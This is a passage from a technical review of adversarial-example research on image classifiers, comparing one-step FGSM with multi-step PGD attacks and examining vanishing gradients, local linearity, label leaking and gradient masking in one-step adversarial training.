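*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) soon challenged this conclusion with a different gradient-based attack. The attack's gradients vanished at first because the inputs to the softmax were so large. Rescaling those inputs restored the gradients, and the paper concludes that a distilled network is no more secure than an ordinary one. FGSM computes its gradient through the same softmax, so vanishing gradients could also explain Papernot and McDaniel's result.

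Taking more steps does not solve this problem. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a 100-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. The attack was ineffective until the class scores were divided by a positive constant. This division doesn't change which class scores highest, so the rescaled model makes the same predictions and is just as robust.

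Another remedy is to use the difference between class scores as the attack's loss instead of cross-entropy. This removes the softmax from the calculation. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) identifies underflow (a number too small to store becoming zero) and rounding as major sources of error, and derives a scaling factor for the loss that keeps the errors from both small.

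### The dispute over the linear explanation

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are "too linear" to resist attack. Their argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, and the second is that real networks behave linearly enough for a single gradient step to find them.

Their evidence for the second claim was FGSM's high success rates and a plot of the ten class scores as one handwritten 4 moved along the FGSM direction. The scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. But the network was a maxout network, whose scores are piecewise linear by construction, so some straight segments were certain to appear. The length of the segments and the change in slope between them have to be measured on more than one image.

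Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the first claim in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear classifier on two artificial classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker had to shift the right half at least as far as grey, a change anyone could see. The classifier was therefore linear but had no adversarial examples in the usual sense.

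They also enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the images took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so 50 times as many pixels did not make the attack easier. They propose that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between classes tilts until it lies very close to the data. This can happen in directions where the training images barely vary, since tilting there reduces accuracy only slightly.

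These are good objections to the claim that linearity causes adversarial examples, but they don't show that FGSM is inaccurate at finding the worst case. On Tanay and Griffin's artificial classes, FGSM would still find the exact worst case, because the classifier is linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested linearity more directly. Along a straight line between two images, a ReLU network stays linear until a unit switches on or off. Their method calculates every switching point, layer by layer, which gives all the linear pieces the line crosses. They applied it to lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and to random lines of the same size.

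The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, usually more than the random lines did. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median FGSM line had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length, but the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false, because an image and its adversarial version do not share a linear piece.

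The number of linear pieces is not enough to tell whether FGSM works, because a thousand pieces with almost the same slope form a nearly straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur accept that exact linearity is a stronger assumption than the explanation needs, so they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the line. They found an average error above 250%. This is much stronger evidence against the linear approximation, and it means the predicted rise in the loss is unreliable on these networks.

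It is weaker evidence against the FGSM step itself. If every gradient entry grew to 3.5 times its original size and kept its sign, the error relative to the original would be 250%, but the step would still point the right way at every point on the line. Large changes in size do occur. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the average gradient of a cross-entropy loss is about 0.000001 near clean images and 0.5 at the nearest adversarial examples. Every FGSM line in Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison ended in a misclassification, so the attack worked on those images despite the bends.

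Some of the nonlinearity comes from the softmax. On the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the target class's pre-softmax score changed almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. This is weaker support for the 2014 view than it may seem, because a clearly curved function can also have a high correlation with a straight line. For example, δ³ between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.92 with a straight line, even though its slope at the start is zero.

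### Later work on local linearity

Researchers have since tried to encourage linearity near the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network became more robust and much less curved after a few rounds of training on adversarial examples. FGSM also became a better test. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy under FGSM was 38 points higher than under 20-step PGD before this training and only 4 points higher afterwards.

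This seems to contradict the idea that networks fail because they are too linear, but steepness and curvature are separate properties. A linear function is easy to attack if it is steep and hard to attack if it is nearly flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved, for a loss that is quadratic near the input, that the straight-line distance to the nearest error is at least

(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1),

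where ν is the largest curvature and c is how far the loss must rise to cause an error. If ‖g‖₂ and c are both 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature approaches zero, and is 0.5 when the curvature is 4. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the link to the curvature of the margin, and *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) traces part of the curvature to the choice of activation function.

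For judging a one-step test, the most useful measure comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They define γ as the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the box:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) − g·δ| over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

By the same subtraction as before, FGSM's loss is within 2γ of the maximum. This bound doesn't require a limit on the second derivatives, so it also covers ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Qin and colleagues measured values of γ around 0.1 for some adversarially trained networks and around 10 for others, depending on the attack used in training. The bound would put FGSM within about 0.2 of the maximum loss for the first group but only within about 20 for the second, which is too loose to be useful.

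Qin and colleagues added γ to the training loss as a penalty, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a similar penalty to keep one-step adversarial training stable. But computing γ exactly is as hard as finding the worst case. Qin and colleagues estimated it with a 50-step gradient search, which can miss the point where the approximation is worst. The true γ may be larger than the estimate, so a low estimate does not prove that FGSM has come close to the maximum.

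## How large is the gap in practice?

A tester can measure how much FGSM overstates robustness by running FGSM and a multi-step attack on the same model, with the same images and the same budget. The difference between the two accuracies ranges from about 4 percentage points to more than 30 in the results below. These models either had no defence or trained on attacks with at least two steps. (Training on one-step attacks can widen the gap much further, which is a separate problem.)

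### Undefended models

Some of the clearest results come from the four undefended ImageNet models that Kurakin and colleagues used in their 2016 transfer experiments. They also attacked each model directly, with the same budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative attack, 20 steps of 1/255 each. The error rates below include the roughly one in five images that the models misclassify without any attack.

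| Model | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3, first copy | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Inception v3, second copy | 66% | 79% | 99% |
| Inception v3, different activation function | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

A tester who ran only FGSM on the first copy would report 35% accuracy. The iterative least-likely-class method reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the FGSM figure was about 35 points too high. The basic iterative method would have given 22%, which is still far too high, even though it also computed 20 gradients per image.

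On the first copy, the basic iterative method caused the model to misclassify 78% of images and pushed the correct class out of its top five guesses for 76%. The attack therefore severely damaged the model's predictions on most images and seems to have had little effect on the rest.

One possible explanation is label smoothing, a training technique that Inception v3 uses by default. It sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%, such as 90%, so the loss starts to rise again once the model's confidence passes the target. Kurakin and colleagues define the attack's loss as the cost function used in training. If that function included label smoothing, raising the loss on an image the model already classifies with very high confidence could make it even more confident in the right answer. An attack that aims at a wrong class avoids this problem.

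The gap also grew with the budget. Kurakin and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception v3, which had a clean accuracy of about 78%, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Step-LL and the iterative least-likely-class method target the same class, so the last column shows the effect of taking more steps.

| Budget | Steps in the iterative attacks | Step-LL | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class | Step-LL minus its iterative version |
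|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 2 or 3 | 30.8% | 31.4% | 23.3% | 7.5 points |
| 4/255 | 5 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 5.5% | 21.7 points |
| 8/255 | 10 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 1.8% | 25.4 points |
| 16/255 | 20 | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% | 28.8 points |

Accuracy under Step-LL rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Step-LL moves in the same direction at both budgets, so on at least 1,150 images the longer step must have overshot a misclassified point that the shorter step had reached. Larger budgets also added little to FGSM's effect, as the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

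At the two smallest budgets, Step-LL also did slightly more damage than the basic iterative method, even though the iterative method computed several times as many gradients. An attack's objective can matter more than its number of steps.

The gap is small when FGSM alone fools the network on nearly every image. For example, Mądry and colleagues tested an undefended MNIST network, and FGSM at a budget of 0.3 cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

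### Models that trained on multi-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues also published paired results in 2017 for two networks trained on PGD. They tested the MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, using 40 PGD steps of 0.01 as their basic attack. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%. FGSM lowered this to 95.6%, and a single 40-step PGD run lowered it to 93.2%. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with a single 100-step run and to 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps. The strongest attack, with 20 restarts of 100 steps, lowered it to 89.3%. Adding restarts lowered accuracy more than lengthening the run did, but it took up to 800 gradients per image instead of 100.

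On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a PGD step size of 2/255, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD was 10.3 points, and the first seven steps accounted for 6.1 of them.

Later defences reached higher accuracy at the same budget, with smaller gaps. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) compared four of them on CIFAR-10. TRADES-AWP trains on ten-step attacks and makes small worst-case changes to the model's weights as well as to the images. The other three train on two-step attacks. ACAT raises the budget gradually during training, DAJAT adds more varied image transformations to ACAT, and NuAT2-WA is an earlier method that averages the model's weights over training.

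The number after "PGD" is the number of steps. (The table's caption in the paper names a ResNet-18, but the clean accuracies match the paper's results for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10.)

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | FGSM minus PGD-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NuAT2-WA | 86.32% | 63.48% | 58.09% | 57.74% | 57.74% | 5.74 points |
| ACAT | 86.71% | 64.08% | 58.76% | 58.64% | 58.53% | 5.55 points |
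| TRADES-AWP | 85.36% | 63.49% | 59.22% | 59.11% | 59.08% | 4.41 points |
| DAJAT | 88.64% | 66.99% | 61.09% | 60.80% | 60.74% | 6.25 points |

Nearly all of the gap appears within 20 steps, and the next 480 steps lower accuracy by at most 0.35 points. Restarts also made little difference. On a ResNet-18 version of DAJAT, increasing the number of starts from one to 1,000 lowered accuracy under 50-step PGD from 55.30% to 54.55%, although 1,000 starts take up to 50,000 gradients per image.

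Accuracy under PGD can level off before the attack has found every error. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 55.36% for ACAT and 56.17% for TRADES-AWP, both about three points below the PGD-500 results. FGSM accuracy was therefore at least 8.7 points above robust accuracy for ACAT and at least 7.3 points above it for TRADES-AWP.

The best attack on an undefended model may also be a poor choice for a defended one. In the 2016 experiments, targeting the least likely class made the model misclassify almost every image. But when Addepalli and colleagues targeted the least likely class with 500-step PGD, the ResNet-18 version of DAJAT kept 85.01% accuracy, about one point below its clean accuracy. Ordinary PGD with the same number of steps lowered it to 55.21%.

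### Why the gap is often smaller on defended models

Part of the explanation is how the gap is calculated. It is the number of images that only the multi-step attack breaks, minus the number that only FGSM breaks. An undefended network usually misclassifies some point in the box around nearly every image, so nearly every image that survives FGSM adds to the gap. A defended network classifies some images correctly throughout the box, and these cannot add to the gap.

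Training on PGD also makes it easier for a single step to increase the loss. It lowers the loss at the worst points PGD finds, which discourages the loss from bending sharply upward inside the box. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss during 20 PGD runs on the same image and found that it levelled off after a few steps, at much lower values on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones. This fits the results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose network had both lower curvature and a smaller gap after adversarial training.

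A single-step attack misses some errors. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. The linear approximation predicted that these changes would lower the loss, so FGSM would not produce them.

A small gap in percentage points can still mean that FGSM missed most of the errors. The last column below shows the drop in accuracy under FGSM divided by the drop under the strongest iterative or PGD attack above.

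| Model and budget | Gap | FGSM's share of the largest drop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undefended Inception v3, ImageNet, 16/255 | 35 points | 55% |
| PGD-trained network, MNIST, 0.3 | 6.3 points | 34% |
| PGD-trained network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10.3 points | 75% |
| DAJAT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.3 points | 78% |
| TRADES-AWP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 points | 83% |

The MNIST network has one of the smaller gaps, but its accuracy drop under FGSM was by far the lowest share of the drop under PGD. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 points under FGSM and by 9.5 under the strongest PGD attack. The gap looks small because the network was highly accurate under every attack, but its error rate was more than twice as high under PGD (10.7%) as under FGSM (4.4%).

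### Comparisons that mix in other differences

Some papers report results for "PGD-1", a one-step attack that is easy to mistake for FGSM. The two are the same only if PGD-1 starts from the clean image and its step size equals the whole perturbation budget.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 76.31% accuracy under PGD-1 and 43.65% under PGD-20, both with a budget of 8/255. Anyone who read the PGD-1 figure as an FGSM result would conclude that FGSM overestimated robust accuracy by nearly 33 points.

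However, the network's clean accuracy was 83.42%, so PGD-1 caused only 18% of the drop that PGD-20 caused. FGSM's share of the drop was 75% to 83% on the defended CIFAR-10 networks above. A similar share here would put accuracy under FGSM at roughly 50% to 54%.

A small step would explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 2/255 when they trained on CIFAR-10. If PGD-1 used the same step size and started from a random point in the box, then on average the random start would barely change the loss, and the step would move each value by slightly less than 2/255 because the projection cuts some moves short. Under the linear approximation, the loss would rise less than a quarter as much as it would with FGSM.

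Unequal budgets cause a similar problem. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* (2025) tests systems that detect attacks on computer networks. It lists a budget of 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD, which takes 100 steps. PGD can therefore change each input feature by up to 1.5 times as much as FGSM can. Even if the loss were linear, so that the extra steps added nothing, PGD would raise it 1.5 times as much. To measure what the extra steps add, a tester would have to run both attacks at the same budget.

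### Does FGSM rank models correctly?

A tester who only wants to choose the more robust of two models may not care about the exact accuracy of either. The model with higher accuracy under FGSM will also have higher accuracy under PGD, unless the gap between its FGSM and PGD accuracy exceeds the other model's gap by more than its lead under FGSM.

For the four defences that Addepalli and colleagues compared, the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD-500 ranges from 4.41 to 6.25 points. Because these gaps differ by at most 1.84 points, any of these defences that leads another by more than that under FGSM also leads it under PGD-500. DAJAT, for example, led TRADES-AWP by 3.50 points under FGSM and still led by 1.66 under PGD-500.

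FGSM was less reliable when the scores were close. ACAT led TRADES-AWP by 0.59 points under FGSM but trailed it by 0.55 under PGD-500 and also trailed it under AutoAttack. TRADES-AWP and NuAT2-WA differed by 0.01 points under FGSM, or one image in 10,000, but by 1.34 points under PGD-500.

A half-point difference is small, and a different set of test images might reverse it again. Random variation in training seems less likely to explain it, at least for ACAT, because robust accuracy under a strong multi-step attack had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points across three training runs of its ResNet-18 version.

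Comparing defended and undefended models is riskier, because their gaps can differ widely. The network in Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. had a gap of 38 points before adversarial training and 4 afterwards. With gaps like these, an undefended model could score 30 points higher than a defended one under FGSM and still be less robust under PGD.

In another reversal, from the 2016 ImageNet results, the Inception v3 model with a different activation function had the highest error of the four models under FGSM but the second lowest under the basic iterative method. With 1,000 images, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The order hardly matters, since the iterative least-likely-class method caused errors on 99% or 100% of the images for every model.

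Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, compared four attacks on five undefended networks and three image datasets, averaging the results over five runs of each attack. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner, search for a small change that causes an error instead of keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, so their results are hard to compare with FGSM's. DeepFool lowered accuracy on MNIST by more than 90 points for four of the five networks, but Zarras et al. note that its changes were easier for people to see.

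The drops under FGSM and PGD, in percentage points, were as follows. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Network | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: PGD | Fashion-MNIST: FGSM | Fashion-MNIST: PGD | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 68 | 33 | 54 | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| LeNet | 11 | 1 | 43 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Simple convolutional | 84 | 86 | 64 | 45 | 43 | 43 |
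| MobileNetV2 | 8 | 3 | 65 | 75 | 3 | 11 |
| VGG11 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 74 | 31 | 38 |

FGSM caused a larger drop than PGD in six of the 15 pairs, by as much as 35 points. This suggests that PGD may have been poorly configured, because it should otherwise rarely do much worse than FGSM at the same budget. Zarras et al. used fixed settings and acknowledge that they did not tune PGD's step size for each model. If the steps were too small or too few, PGD would have searched only part of the box.

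On MNIST, VGG11 lost the least accuracy under FGSM and LeNet lost the least under PGD. Zarras et al. attribute VGG11's resistance to FGSM to its depth, and suggest that its learned patterns became fragile under PGD. They did not test these explanations, and a poorly tuned PGD attack could also have changed the ranking. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For example, LeNet's reported drop on MNIST under DeepFool (93 points) is larger than its clean accuracy (91%).

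FGSM and PGD ranked all five networks in the same order on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracies follow that order too, from 18% for MobileNetV2 to 61% for the simple convolutional network, so the agreement may not show that FGSM can rank models by robustness. MobileNetV2 lost the least accuracy under both attacks, but it had little to lose, since random guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

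## How can a model pass a one-step test and fail stronger ones?

One-step tests are least reliable on models trained on one-step attacks. Such a model can classify FGSM or Step-LL images almost as accurately as clean ones, yet misclassify nearly all images produced by a multi-step attack with the same perturbation budget.

### An ImageNet model trained on Step-LL

Kurakin and colleagues reported a clear case in 2016. They trained an Inception v3 model on ImageNet and replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with Step-LL versions. They randomly chose a new perturbation budget of up to 16/255 for each attacked image, because models trained at a single budget had become robust only to that budget.

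The trained model classified 77.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.4% for an undefended copy. The table shows the trained model's accuracy under three attacks, with the change from the undefended copy in brackets.

| Budget | Step-LL | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 73.5% (+42.7) | 30.0% (−1.4) | 29.1% (+5.8) |
| 4/255 | 74.0% (+46.8) | 25.2% (−2.9) | 7.5% (+2.0) |
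| 8/255 | 74.5% (+47.3) | 23.5% (−2.9) | 3.0% (+1.2) |
| 16/255 | 73.9% (+44.4) | 23.2% (−2.7) | 1.5% (+0.8) |

At 16/255, the trained model kept 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL, compared with 29.5% for the undefended model. Under the 20-step iterative version of the same attack, accuracy was 1.5% for the trained model and 0.7% for the undefended one. Training therefore prevented almost all of the accuracy loss from the one-step attack but almost none from the iterative version. Under the basic iterative method, the trained model was slightly less accurate than the undefended one at every budget.

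Step-LL lowered the trained model's accuracy by 3.7 points, about 5% of the drop caused by the iterative attack. On the undefended model, Step-LL caused a drop about 63% as large as the iterative attack's.

A tester could have run several one-step attacks without noticing the problem, because the model also resisted the other one-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried. When they doubled the number of filters in each layer, accuracy under one-step attacks came close to clean accuracy, but none of the models they trained came close under iterative attacks.

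Kurakin and colleagues reported the failure but argued that the model still had some indirect protection against black-box attackers, since iterative examples transferred poorly between models and the model resisted one-step examples. Their argument relied on the assumption, which later turned out to be wrong, that one-step examples from another model would do no more damage than the model's own.

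### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM instead of Step-LL, the model classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 87.0% on FGSM images at a budget of 16/255, and 88.7% at 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 87.0% figure overstated robust accuracy by at least 10.4 points.

A model can pass a one-step test and fail stronger ones because of label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so its changes to the image depend on that label. If these changes are simple and predictable enough, a model that sees many of them in training can learn to recognise which label produced them. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" named this effect, and defines a label as leaked if the model classifies the image correctly when the attacker used the true label, but incorrectly when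 the attacker did not.

He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this mechanism directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until it suddenly lost its resistance to multi-step attacks. They then gave each image a random label, ran FGSM as if that label were correct, and checked whether the network predicted the random label. An ordinary network should do so less than 10% of the time, because the random label is right for only one image in ten and FGSM pushes the prediction away from it. The network trained with perturbations of 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time, so its predictions depended mostly on the perturbation rather than the image. The network trained at 8/255 did so only about 40% of the time.

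He and colleagues also removed one of the 64 channels in the first layer of the network trained at 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while its clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of its apparent robustness depended on that channel.

Label leaking can also be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM in 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels on 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than the leaked labels prevented, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy at most of the budgets they tried.

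"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends testing robustness without the true label, either with Step-LL or by running FGSM with the class that the model predicts for the clean image. For training, it recommends Step-LL or a random target class. After 90,000 training steps, models trained in these two ways had about 72% accuracy under FGSM at 16/255. A model trained on FGSM with predicted labels had 40.0%, barely above the 36.7% of a model with no adversarial training.

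Using predicted labels instead of true ones stops the attack from leaking the true label, but it does not make the test reliable. Suppose a model has 77% clean accuracy and can perfectly recover the label used in an FGSM step. If the tester uses true labels, the model scores 100% under attack, which is obviously wrong because it exceeds the clean accuracy. With predicted labels, the model repeats its clean predictions and scores 77%, so it looks perfectly robust and the tester no longer has a warning sign.

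The Step-LL results show that the larger failure does not depend on the true label. Kurakin and colleagues did not use the true label to make the Step-LL attacks, and accuracy under them stayed below clean accuracy, as it should. The model still failed on 98.5% of images under the iterative attack.

Some researchers have kept using FGSM with the true label despite the risk of label leaking. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, chose it for their experiments because they found that it did more damage than Step-LL or a one-step attack toward a random class, both to an undefended network and to networks trained on any of the three attacks.

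### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, offered a more general explanation. Adversarial training ideally chooses the model's parameters, θ, to minimise the average worst-case loss:

minimise the average of max L_θ(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

One-step adversarial training replaces the maximum with the loss at a single point:

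minimise the average of L_θ(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL_θ(x, y)), y).

The model's parameters now determine both how it classifies the attacked image and the gradient that the attacker uses to make that image, so the training loss can be low for two reasons. In the robust solution, the loss is low everywhere in the box, so FGSM can't find a point where it is high. In the degenerate solution, points with a high loss remain, but the loss curves so sharply near the clean image that the gradient there doesn't lead to them.

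A small change to a model can make FGSM move in the wrong direction. Suppose the input is a single number, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1 − 2δ. FGSM moves to δ = 1 and causes an error. Adding 0.3 sin(10δ) to the margin, with the angle in radians, changes it by at most 0.3 but reverses its slope at δ = 0, so FGSM moves to δ = −1 instead.

| Margin function | Slope at δ = 0 | FGSM moves to | Margin there | Loss there | Lowest margin in the box |
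|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 − 2δ | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1.31 | −1 |
| 1 − 2δ + 0.3 sin(10δ) | 1 | −1 | 3.16 | 0.04 | −1.16 |

During training, the loss on the FGSM example falls from 1.31 to 0.04, but the model still misclassifies the input at δ = 1, by a slightly wider margin than before.

Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. It is also a form of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines gradient masking as a defence mechanism that keeps a model from revealing meaningful gradients. Here the masking arose from ordinary training on a weak attack, without anyone designing it.

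The argument shows that a sufficiently flexible model can reach a degenerate solution. Tramèr and colleagues determined experimentally whether real training leads to one.

### Evidence that the attack becomes weaker

They examined the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 from the 2016 experiments and trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. For 1,000 random test images, they compared the loss after Step-LL with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. Step-LL reached 19% of that loss on the standard Inception v3 and 7% on the trained one. The shares for Inception ResNet v2 were 17% and 8%. (The paper describes the first result as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but the figure must be the share attained, since it falls as the attack gets weaker.)

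The attack makes the standard model misclassify most images while reaching only 19% of the maximum loss, because the loss can keep rising long after the prediction has become wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared the directions of the one-step and multi-step changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.13 on the standard Inception v3 and 0.02 on the trained one. If both attacks changed every input value by the full budget, these averages would mean that they moved 56.5% of the values in the same direction on the standard model and 51% on the trained one. On the trained model, the single step predicted the direction of the multi-step change hardly better than chance.

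The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with training, so a flat loss near the clean image does not explain why the gradient was uninformative. The trained model's loss was steep there, but its gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction.

Learned resistance to Step-LL images can't fully explain the trained model's result, because the Step-LL examples made from that model were weaker. Tramèr and colleagues tested Step-LL examples from the standard and trained versions of Inception v3 on an undefended Inception v4. Examples from the standard version produced an error rate of 39.2%, while those from the trained version produced 31.1%. The Inception v4 had never trained on attacks, so the difference must have come from the examples.

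They also took 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes per image that followed the gradient as closely as possible and caused an error. On the trained model, at the larger budgets, they found no such change for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. Most of these images would pass a test that follows the local gradient, although other attacks could still cause errors on many of them.

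Vivek and colleagues found more evidence by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and saving a copy after each pass through the data. They computed FGSM examples on every saved copy and tested them on the final model. Examples from early copies did much more damage than examples from late ones, though one would expect the opposite if the attack fitted the final model better as training went on. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 56.09% at 8/255 and 22.87% at 16/255.

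*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked the attack's strength during one-step training on MNIST. The strength increased at first and then fell rapidly, so the network ended up training on examples that were no longer adversarial.

### Transferred attacks and R+FGSM

If the gradient is misleading only near the clean image, an attacker can get around the problem with little computation. Tramèr and colleagues tried two ways of doing this: computing the gradient on another model, and moving a short random distance before computing it.

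They called the randomised attack R+FGSM. With a random move of size α, where α is smaller than ε, it is

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where each zᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero,

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′L(x′, y)).

The attack computes only one gradient, so it is still a one-step attack. The two moves together stay within the budget. R+Step-LL makes the same change to Step-LL.

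If the loss is linear, R+FGSM should be weaker than FGSM. At α = ε/2, the setting used on ImageNet, the random move raises the loss for about half of the input values, and the second move takes these to the full budget. For the other half, the second move cancels the first. The expected rise in a linear loss is therefore ½ε‖g‖₁, half of what FGSM achieves. If R+FGSM does more damage than FGSM, the linear approximation at the clean image must be poor.

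The table shows error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256, except for the clean error rates, which are for the full test set. The transferred examples are Step-LL images computed on an undefended Inception v4. The last column gives error rates under an iterative attack with two gradients.

| Model | Clean | Step-LL | Transferred Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step iterative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
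| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL-trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL-trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Step-LL did more damage to the standard models when the attacker had access to the model's gradients, but more damage to the trained models when the attacker did not. White-box Step-LL raised the error of the trained Inception v3 by 4.6 points, while Step-LL examples from Inception v4 raised it by 14.3. This contradicts the earlier argument that the model would be safe from black-box attackers because it resisted one-step attacks.

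The random move made an even larger difference, raising the error of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8% without requiring another gradient. R+Step-LL also caused more errors than the two-step iterative attack, even though the iterative attack chose its first step with a gradient rather than at random. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the trained model's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On Inception ResNet v2, however, the two-step attack was stronger.

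R+FGSM and transferred examples also both worked on MNIST, but which was stronger depended on the network. One convolutional network trained on FGSM had an error rate of 4.3% under FGSM, 40.6% under R+FGSM and at most 17.9% with transferred examples. Another had an error rate of 3.7% under FGSM, 17.1% under R+FGSM and up to 29.3% with transferred examples. A tester who tried only R+FGSM or only transferred examples could therefore greatly underestimate a network's vulnerability.

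These MNIST networks were trained on FGSM with predicted labels to avoid label leaking. After training, FGSM reached about 0% of the highest loss found on two of the convolutional architectures, down from 17% and 25%. This is further evidence that using predicted labels instead of true ones does not prevent a degenerate solution.

R+FGSM, a randomised version of FGSM, exposed models that had trained on plain one-step attacks. But a model that trains on R+FGSM can learn to pass that test too without becoming robust. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM for 100 passes through the data. It had over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

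### When one-step training does not fail

FGSM training doesn't always lead to the degenerate solution. A fully connected MNIST network remained close to linear after FGSM training, and FGSM still reached 16% of the highest loss found. Another network, trained with some input pixels randomly dropped, had about the same error under FGSM (11.6%) as under R+FGSM (11.1%). Tramèr and colleagues suggested that dropping pixels made the training attacks more varied. But input dropout helped their other architectures only slightly, and earlier work had found that it substantially reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

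Random starts have also worked better in later research than they did in the 2017 MNIST experiment. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes work in which FGSM training with random starts produced models that were robust to PGD. It also reports that FGSM is surprisingly stable for fine-tuning a pretrained model.

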